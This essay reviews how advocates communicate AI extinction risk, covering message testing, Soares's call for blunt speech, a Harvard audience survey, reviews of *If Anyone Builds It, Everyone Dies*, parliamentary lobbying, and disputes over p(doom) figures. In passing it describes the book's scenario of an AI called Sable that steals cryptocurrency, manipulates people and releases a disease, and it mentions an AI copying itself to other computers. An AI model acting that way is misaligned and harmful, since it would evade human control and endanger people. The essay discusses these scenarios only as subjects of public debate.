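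Mentioning catastrophe may not have been necessary to win support for the policies. In the July round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures, and some liberals doubted that companies would obey or that the government could enforce the rules. A campaigner who wants only these six policies could apparently discuss only current problems. Fear of catastrophe might still make people care more about the policies or keep supporting them when they become expensive, but agreement in a focus group can't show whether it would.

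Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised great gains in health, food production and economic growth. Participants didn't believe many of the claims, but Engagious says the script contained many weak arguments, and a real opponent would probably choose better ones. Some of the conservative men thought of a better argument themselves, that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. Most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

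Both sets of tests come from organisations with an interest in the subject. The Seismic Foundation says it uses media and data to "create urgency" and encourage action. In July 2025 it announced that people care about AI because of their children, relationships and jobs. Three months later, the message test supported a campaign on those themes. Engagious is paid to advise on messages, does not name a client, and was judging a script it had rewritten. The findings may still be right, but researchers with no campaign to run have not yet repeated them.

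### What the new supporters would be supporting

People who join a campaign because they are worried about jobs may want policies that do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Retraining, generous unemployment pay or a tax on companies that replace staff could satisfy an employee, and a ban on chatbots for under-16s could satisfy a parent. A government could adopt all of these policies while companies kept building systems that nobody knew how to control. Readers on the EA Forum made a similar objection in 2022 to milder descriptions of AI risk.

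Trippenbach and colleagues reply that some remedies for everyday harms also reduce the larger danger. After a chatbot contributes to a suicide, a government might require companies to test their systems before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. A regulator that learns to test chatbots for their effects on teenagers would have some of the staff, legal powers and experience needed to test for worse harms. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into a single cause, though they don't claim that AI policy will develop the same way.

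How much carries over depends on the details of the law. A test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not reveal whether an AI system would copy itself to another company's computers. An auditor who could examine only products on sale would miss a system that a company was still using internally, and the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could stall at age limits and symbolic bans, which might calm the public without making anybody much safer. The campaign could also lead opponents to call the subject a moral panic. They conclude that campaigners must deliberately present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules, because the connection may never happen by itself.

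There is some evidence that supporters would listen. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns about AI, including job losses and plagiarism, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Somebody who worries a lot about one effect of AI tends to worry about the others. But this could mean that some people are just more anxious about AI in general. It doesn't show that making a person more worried about jobs will make them more worried about anything else.

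The two groups could also come to want opposite things. Halting the development of advanced AI might prevent extinction, but so much of the economy now depends on investment in AI that a sudden halt could cause a recession and put people out of work. A campaigner who had built a movement on job security would then be asking its members to risk their own jobs. Support gained this way is probably dependable for testing and incident reports, which require no sacrifice from most voters, but much less dependable for a pause.

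Listeners may also feel misled when the subject changes. Someone who joins a group to protect children from chatbots, and learns a year later that its leaders mainly fear human extinction, could reasonably wonder what else they have not mentioned. Opponents would gladly point out the omission. Even if the approach is not deceptive, resentment alone could undo much of the campaign's progress.

The Engagious script reduces this risk by having one speaker cover jobs, Hugging Face and the threat to humanity in one sitting, so nobody discovers the speaker's real worry later. The strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues propose is riskier, since it could take years and several campaigns to get from chatbots to catastrophe, and many supporters would hear only the beginning. Neither group of researchers asked listeners whether they trusted the speaker less after the subject changed. Advocates who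 state the danger bluntly from the start avoid this problem, but they have to get people to listen without first talking about something familiar.

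## Stating the danger bluntly

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that people are much readier to hear about extinction than is assumed by advocates who begin with jobs or chatbots. He also argued that anyone who fears AI should say so, loudly and often, even if they work in policy. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to stop the race to build superintelligence. At the time, he was about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

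### Why Soares wants advocates to speak plainly

Soares argues that listeners take social cues from the speaker. They conclude that believing AI could kill everyone is shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the belief seriously if the speaker treats the threat as obvious and serious. He thinks many advocates mistake their own discomfort at saying something for evidence that it would be badly received.

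He described a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was that AI would start improving itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps beginning within three years.

In Soares's view, the guests' caution had drawbacks. An advocate who fears superintelligence but talks only about AI-assisted weapons spends the meeting on a lesser problem and leaves the official confused about what matters. Listeners may sense that the advocate is holding something back. The advocate also has to return a year later and explain that the real danger is something else.

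Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the problem plainly, which he thinks a speaker can do politely. A senator can hear the speaker's view without agreeing and still work with them on other things. A commenter warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it, because the listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are an idiot, and may feel unable to ask for reasons. Soares agreed that speakers should not condescend or pretend to find something obvious.

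### SB 1047 and the book's endorsements

Soares also believes that weak wording leads to weak policy. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of whom were his friends, to say outright that AI threatens extinction and to design the bill to prevent that. They did not take his advice, the legislature weakened the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

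One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both treated AI as an ordinary industry. Soares thought that was a natural way to read a bill that asked for annual reports, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for much more.

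The quotations are weak evidence. Neither mentions SB 1047, and a politician who had understood the warning but didn't believe it could have said the same things. A commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting a stronger one, given that AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the mild version. Soares replied that he had wanted a bill aimed squarely at extinction, not just a harsher one. He remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that this could be hindsight. He also conceded that the veto could not settle his disagreement with his friend, because they had each interpreted the veto to fit what they already believed.

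His main evidence is how people responded to the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also did well with people they reached through loose personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Cold emails to celebrities like Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

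Soares himself reported that elected officials who praised the book in private would not do so in public. This makes his account more trustworthy but also shows its limits, because elected officials are the people he most needs to persuade. One reader found the argument only moderately convincing because so much depended on how Soares had gathered the endorsements. Nobody knows whether a milder book by the same authors would have won as much praise.

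The advice may also suit 2025 better than earlier years. Another commenter, who helped write a report mostly in 2023, met strong resistance to printing the word "extinction" or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The commenter thought bluntness could easily backfire then, but no longer. By September 2026, Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, who had both worked at Anthropic, were among those publicly warning of extinction.

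### A best estimate and a condition

Nanda asks listeners to accept a probability of at least 1%, whatever the speaker's own estimate. Soares wants speakers to say how bad they think the situation is, for example, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Someone can believe that without being close to certain, since AI only has to be more likely to kill you than heart disease is. One of his bad examples is a speaker who believes the danger is substantial but says that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences are so huge.

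A speaker who never mentions a small probability gives listeners no reason to object that the argument is a Pascal's mugging. The objection is common. One commenter who had read many discussions under blog posts critical of effective altruism found a widespread belief that the movement wants people to worry about AI because of a low probability of a terrible outcome, which people regarded as a dishonest trick. Soares blamed advocates who resort to arguing from the small chance.

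The book's title also makes the claim conditional. Leaving aside other causes of extinction, the risk has two parts:

P(everyone dies) = P(someone builds it) × P(everyone dies | someone builds it)

The title is only about the second part. Suppose a speaker puts the probability of that part at 95%. If there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence, the total risk is about 48%. If governments could reduce that chance to 2%, the total risk would fall to about 2%, even though the speaker's opinion of superintelligence would be the same. A conditional claim therefore directs attention to a decision that people can still make. It also lets a speaker be very pessimistic about the technology but hopeful about the future.

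However, the title gives no date, so a listener can agree with it and leave the problem to the next century. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) calls this a reasonable reply to the basic case, since each step might take a long time and people may understand AI much better by then. Alexander, a blogger who puts his own p(doom) below 25%, thinks it is hard to justify putting the chance of disaster in the next decade below 5–10%.

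Soares's approach also works less well for speakers who think the risk is low. A researcher who puts it at 2% can say so without apologising, but the listener can still object that the probability is small. Soares said that almost nobody who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small. Other commenters disagreed, and one recalled a well-known sceptic whose estimate was about 1%.

### Less certain or less brave

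Yudkowsky's message is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. He contrasts this with a message he associates with effective altruists, that it is hard to predict what superintelligence would do, but there is "a worryingly high chance" that it would kill everyone. He seems to think people choose the second message largely because it is acceptable in polite company.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied that he and Yudkowsky differed mainly about how confident anyone can be. From his own reading of the arguments, Muehlhauser had thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. But he was more agnostic after considering how other kinds of forecast had fared and giving some weight to the many people who had thought about the subject and disagreed.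 He had not consistently thought that catastrophe was more likely than not. He doubted that anyone could be very sure about a poorly understood technology arriving in poorly understood circumstances.

This is a serious problem for Soares's advice. Suppose someone's own reading of the arguments suggests a 70% chance of catastrophe, while colleagues she respects say 10%. If she gives the two figures equal weight, her overall estimate is 40%. Stating the 70% would sound bolder, but she would bet based on the 40%, so if she says "a worryingly high chance", she is describing her view accurately and not showing a lack of courage.

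Soares thinks advocates get so absorbed in whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they sound unsure about everything. He thinks most of them agree that companies are recklessly trying to build something they barely understand, and that they could say so first. A commenter who leaned towards 25% replied that he could not honestly just say "this should stop", because some ways of stopping might make things worse. He compared saying it to Iranian leftists calling for the end of the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Another commenter thought people with this worry often leave out the important point that they would want AI development to stop if someone could arrange it well.

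The milder wording can also hide a speaker's doubt that the danger is real. One person who responded to Muehlhauser suspected that some effective altruists privately think the idea is nonsense, but talk of a worrying chance because their friends expect it. Another asked how outsiders interpret the two messages. They might take "AI will kill us all" as exaggeration, and "there's a high risk" as a polite way of saying that it almost certainly won't. Nobody in the discussion mentioned a test of either guess.

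Muehlhauser wanted people who agree with Yudkowsky to argue loudly and repeatedly, because he thought a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he credited most of the concrete progress so far, such as government AI safety institutes and export controls on chips, to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. A critic replied, without much confidence, that those efforts might have done more harm than good, partly because the people involved often could not say what really motivated them.

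### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a public talk about the book at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he wrote with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, reports how the audience's opinions changed. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

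People answered AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment before and after the event, choosing one of seven probability bands. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before-and-after answers of 89. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

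| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The change in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, going from 93% to 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

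The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and its median estimate beforehand was far above the 10% that AI researchers gave in AI Impacts' latest survey. Part of that gap probably comes from asking people to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. The study had no control group or later follow-up to check whether the change lasted. People answered the second survey immediately after an hour on the subject, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

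Still, nine of the 15 people with little prior familiarity became more worried, and none became less worried. Extinction came last when Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between short messages, but this audience heard the reasons at length. Kestin and Soares suggest that the ten experts may have taken some of the objections more seriously, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better. But only two of them changed their answers, which could easily be chance. No similar audience heard a milder talk, so we also can't tell whether people responded to Soares's bluntness or simply to a clear explanation.

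### What reviewers made of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. According to MIRI, it reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and appeared on The New Yorker's list of the year's best books. The sales are weaker evidence of a receptive public than they look, because Soares had asked sympathetic readers to order early to get the book onto bestseller lists. Its translations suggest wider interest, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists seven, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese.

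The title did get some reviewers to discuss whether the claim is true. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said that with a claim like this, nothing about the book matters except whether it is right. Kraus (2025) also focused on the argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and thought it depended on open questions.

A blunt prediction also draws attention to the record of the person making it. In a Guardian review, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) pointed out that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He added that someone can be overconfident and inconsistent, and habitually predict doom, and still be right, and that readers have every incentive not to believe the book. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus placed the truth somewhere between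 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had called the book the most important of the decade, and the New York Times, which had likened it to Scientology.

Several reviewers complained about the book's explanation and wanted better support for its claim rather than a milder one. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises it did not fully explain. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the EA Forum, expressed disappointment that the book did not give a clear account of why experts are worried.

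Alexander would recommend the book to ordinary readers, but he thought two choices made it needlessly easy to dismiss. Its central story follows an AI called Sable that steals cryptocurrency, recruits people who think it is their boyfriend and releases a disease that causes cancer. Each twist gives the reader another chance to decide that the story sounds crazy. The book also dwells on enforcing a ban on advanced AI, if necessary by bombing the data centres of countries that break it, even those that threaten nuclear war. Alexander accepted that this follows from the authors' beliefs and resembles ordinary arms control, but he would have mentioned it only briefly because hostile critics like to quote it.

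Alexander also doubted that any rewording of the case would be enough. People constantly hear of dangers that would change everything if they were real, such as collapsing sperm counts or dying insects. They can't investigate them all, so they wait for firmer evidence, even when experts say the chance of disaster is 5–10%. Waiting has prevented many drastic responses to disasters that never came, but it also left people unprepared for COVID-19. He suggested that advocates explain why AI deserves to be an exception, which even a blunt statement of the danger may not do.

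### Campaigners and lawmakers

A PauseAI organiser who commented on Soares's post had changed their mind about starting with other harms. They had expected people who joined over jobs or copyright to start worrying about extinction later, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, nobody joined as a result. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction risk in everything it does, but gave no figures showing that this recruits more people.

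Blunt talk about the danger can turn into condemnation of people. Another commenter wanted advocates to call those who build advanced AI evil and to ostracise them. The argument soon turned to comparisons with Nazi officials. An OpenAI safety researcher who took the risk seriously and had preordered Soares's book said such comparisons made him less willing to talk to the people making them. Soares, who was moderating, ruled that debating whether AI company staff are evil was a distraction from his subject.

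The most detailed evidence about legislators comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of those she met supported ControlAI's statement, though people had told the group that lawmakers would never support one so strong.

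But she advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and a policy adviser who isn't well known will have to prove it from scratch. She is still blunt about the subject, but she starts with the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement and lets the parliamentarian read the list of signatories, so that the claim has the authority of experts behind it. She then explains how companies develop AI and why they might lose control of it.

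The statement she asks lawmakers to support is also much milder than the title of Soares's book. It cites the 2023 warning about extinction, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A lawmaker can sign it without believing that everyone will probably die and without supporting a halt.

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had gathered signatures from 125 parliamentarians with about three staff and no existing contacts, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Almost half of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The post comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare a conflict of interest. They compare the campaign with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion and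 led to a climate law within three and a half years. ControlAI's supporters have secured two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment giving ministers the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May.

The people who decide government policy have been harder to reach. lgonza's post lists about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister over roughly the same period, compared with at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings for the industry and its supporters. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff, which shows that they will listen but not that they agree. Congressman Brad Sherman held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing and recommended it, but he had been worried about superintelligent machines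 since at least 2007.

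## Objecting to the number itself

Soares wanted advocates to say how bad they think the situation is, and two Anthropic researchers did so before an enormous audience on 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Minutes later, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, he got support from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

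Axios reported over 110 million views of Coxon's post, and Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* later reported 164.8 million. The Tom's Guide writer's mother had texted to ask why the researcher would say such a thing.

Many people outside the industry took the posts as a safety alarm. Others thought Hubinger had blundered, or that Anthropic was using fear to market itself a few weeks before selling shares to the public. Axios attributed much of the shock to AI labs and the public understanding such numbers differently. People in a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure the passengers would assume an engineer had measured.

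Geoffrey Hinton both dismissed such estimates as guesses and defended one of them within a month. In August he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). In September he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's 10% was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

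The figure also changed as people repeated it. Coxon's sentence had a deadline of around 2030 but no probability, while Hubinger's had a probability and a deadline of 2036. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (Irish Times, 2026) combined them into a chance of more than 10% that everyone would be dead by the next World Cup. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026), in the same newspaper, attributed the 10% to Coxon. The change of deadline matters because a 10% risk, spread evenly, is about 1% a year over ten years but about 2.6% a year over four.

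### No data behind the figure

The most thorough attack on p(doom) predates the posts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

A forecaster can count past cases, as insurers do, but the cases have to resemble the one in question. Nobody has such a "reference class" for extinction from AI. People have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

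A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers have never seen a planet-killing asteroid hit the Earth, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a large one would hit. No comparable theory connects computing power to a loss of control.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

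When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added a preface to head off misreadings. They think numerical forecasts are usually good, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects. They do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. They object that people are used to percentages that come from a tested method, so when a percentage has no such method behind it, people trust it more than they should. They did not expect advocates to stop using the numbers and were writing mainly for the officials who hear them.

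Others made the same complaint more bluntly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thought that averaging many such hunches just produces another hunch. She also wrongly gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what we want to happen. She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the gloomier forecasters. That is itself a judgement about how likely the catastrophe is, which is hard to avoid when saying anything useful about a danger.

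Tim Harford, an economist, asked in the Financial Times what p(doom) figures are for. People make predictions as small talk, to attract attention, to build a reputation and sometimes to make better decisions. He suspected that swapping p(doom) figures might be a way of avoiding serious conversations about AI. He also gave the example of a mainframe computer maker that asked the wrong question when it carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been accurate, but the company had not considered that customers would want that power in laptops and games consoles.

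### What a rough estimate is good for

Critics are right that nobody has measured the risk, but people still can't do without an estimate, because a government that decides a precaution isn't worth the money has already judged the risk to be low. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that nobody can show that the risk is negligible any more than they can show that it is 10%. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the danger turns out to be tiny, but wanted them to be adequate if it turns out to be large.

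How precise the estimate has to be depends on the decision. A precaution is worth its cost if the risk is above a threshold:

threshold = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × total loss)

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values each life at $1 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people count as a loss of $8,000 trillion. A testing programme that costs $50 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.06%. A pause in AI development that costs $20 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.5%. The typical superforecaster, who puts the risk at 0.38%, and the typical AI expert, who puts it at 3%, should both want the testing. They would disagree about the pause, and no data could settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive policies. They say that governments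 owe an explanation above all when a policy is costly and its costs fall unevenly.

They also limit the objection to public policy, and accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Nanda mostly wanted individuals to choose a career in safety research, which forces nothing on anybody else. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) describes a similar private decision. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The size of the risk still matters, because they would have to remove only a hundredth of a 10% risk but more than a quarter of a 0.38% risk.

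A forecaster who gives no explanation might still ask to be trusted because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two predict different sets of events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart confidently under a common scoring rule. This overstates the difficulty, since a tester could ask both about the same events. On the same assumptions, roughly a thousand questions about events less likely than 1% would then be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that skill at forecasting rare events in politics or finance may not carry over to superintelligence, and this objection still holds.

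Narayanan and Kapoor think the published figures are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Some scoring rules also discourage very low forecasts, because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. These are good reasons to lower the figures, but they don't show by how much.

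A commenter on the 2024 essay raised a different objection, that people quote p(doom) without specifying what will be done about the danger. The chance of an asteroid killing everyone is lower if we count our attempts to deflect it, so astronomers leave those attempts out when they ask whether deflection is worth paying for. Nobody can leave people out of a forecast about AI, because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable simply because customers want products that work. Two speakers who say 10% may therefore be imagining very different amounts of effort to reduce the danger. Kestin and Soares dealt with this at Harvard by telling the audience to assume that nobody would restrain the companies, but few people who quote a p(doom) state such an assumption.

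Scientists once answered a worry about extinction with a calculation. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how, in 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reaction could produce it, and the first bomb test went ahead in 1945. AI researchers don't have equations like these. The example is a good argument for trying to develop them, as Gowers's institute hopes to do, but it doesn't show what to say in the meantime.

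Numbers at least expose disagreement. Two people who put the risk at 0.4% and 40% know they disagree, whereas both could call it "serious" and think they shared a view. Numbers also show whether opinion is changing. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, compared extinction forecasts with surveys of expected inflation. Economists have collected such expectations since the 1960s and learn from how they change. The comparison is imperfect, because economists find out every year what inflation was.

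### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Shendruk also objects that talk of extinction makes people worry less about harm AI is already doing. She cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including one in which scammers used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. The journal Nature made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Harford extends the worry to other disasters, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and says the most dangerous risks are those we have stopped watching.

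Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument in steps. Critics say that warnings of extinction increase investment in AI, let technology executives dominate policy debates, and turn companies' and legislators' attention to the future, and that present harms are neglected as a result. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings increase investment. Investment in generative AI rose about eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the new interest in extinction. They add that more money could pay for work on both present harms and extinction risk. Uuk has a side in this dispute as an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

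In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument with three online experiments. They ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening lines, one group about extinction, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

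The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms. People thought present harms more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. When they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 points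 lower to 0.4 points higher, which makes a drop as large as the first one unlikely.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss present harms. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate them all highly. Most critics who talk about distraction are concerned with front-page space and parliamentary time, which are limited. The experiments also measured opinions straight after people read a handful of headlines, not after weeks of coverage like that of September 2026. Someone could accept every result and still believe that legislators spend their hearings on superintelligence and never get to fraud. To test that, researchers would have to compare what legislators and newsrooms did before and after such coverage.

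### Fear as advertising

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that an extinction warning also advertises the product. He reasoned that companies worth trillions of dollars must appear to sell the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could end history. He wrote that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle some work emails. He did not accuse Coxon of lying, but thought a warning could be both alarmist and an advertisement, whatever the speaker intended.

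People tend to confuse three questions here: whether the warnings help to sell AI, whether the people giving them are sincere, and whether the warnings are true. A company that sells flood barriers profits from flood warnings, but its profits don't determine whether the town will flood.

Nobody has produced figures on sales. Serazio examined more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that companies prefer to promise convenience in the airtime they pay for. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings are bad for business, because politicians were already using them to call for hearings and pauses just as both companies prepared to sell shares. It calls the warnings "a massive failure" if they are meant as marketing. It also notes that whistleblowers can gain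 book deals and podcast appearances, but that this doesn't make them wrong.

Alexander (2026) replied to the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* with more evidence that the warnings are sincere. He pointed out that researchers with no company to promote are also worried, as the AI Impacts survey found, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed. The second point is hard to reconcile with a plan to raise share prices. People may still sincerely hold a belief that their employers find useful.

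Opponents of the warnings also disagree about whose interests the warnings serve. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described mostly left-leaning critics dismissing Coxon's post as another industry scare. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described accounts on X that called the same warnings a "psyop" serving left-wing or globalist agendas, or OpenAI and Anthropic. He found industry insiders among those spreading this story. Johnston sympathises with the people giving the warnings, and accepts that well-funded groups promote these warnings.

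Even if the warnings are sincere, they may be false. Narayanan and Kapoor complain in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that hardly anyone considers this. They write that the public debate is only about whether the people raising the alarm are benevolent geniuses or evil ones.

A speaker's motives matter more when they give only a number. A listener can check an argument about why AI systems might seek power without trusting the speaker. Hubinger did not explain how he reached his 10%, so anyone who accepts it relies on his judgement and honesty, and a rumour about Anthropic's share sale is enough to undermine trust in both. Speakers who work for AI companies therefore have the most to gain from giving their reasons along with the figure, or instead of it.

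### What to say instead of a single figure

The alternative is to use words, such as "a serious risk". Words don't imply that anyone has measured the risk, and they leave no percentage to misquote, but people understand them very differently. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

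Later experiments found that readers have the same trouble. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" to mean a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" to mean one below 10%. Readers took both phrases to mean chances closer to 50%, and their interpretations varied with what they already believed about climate change. Printing the numerical range next to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. This suggests that if someone thinks extinction has a 1% chance and calls it "very unlikely", many listeners may imagine a much higher figure, although in Sandman's experience some round it down to nothing. Saying "unlikely, perhaps 1 to 5%" would probably work better than either the words or the number alone. Nobody seems to have tested this with extinction from AI.

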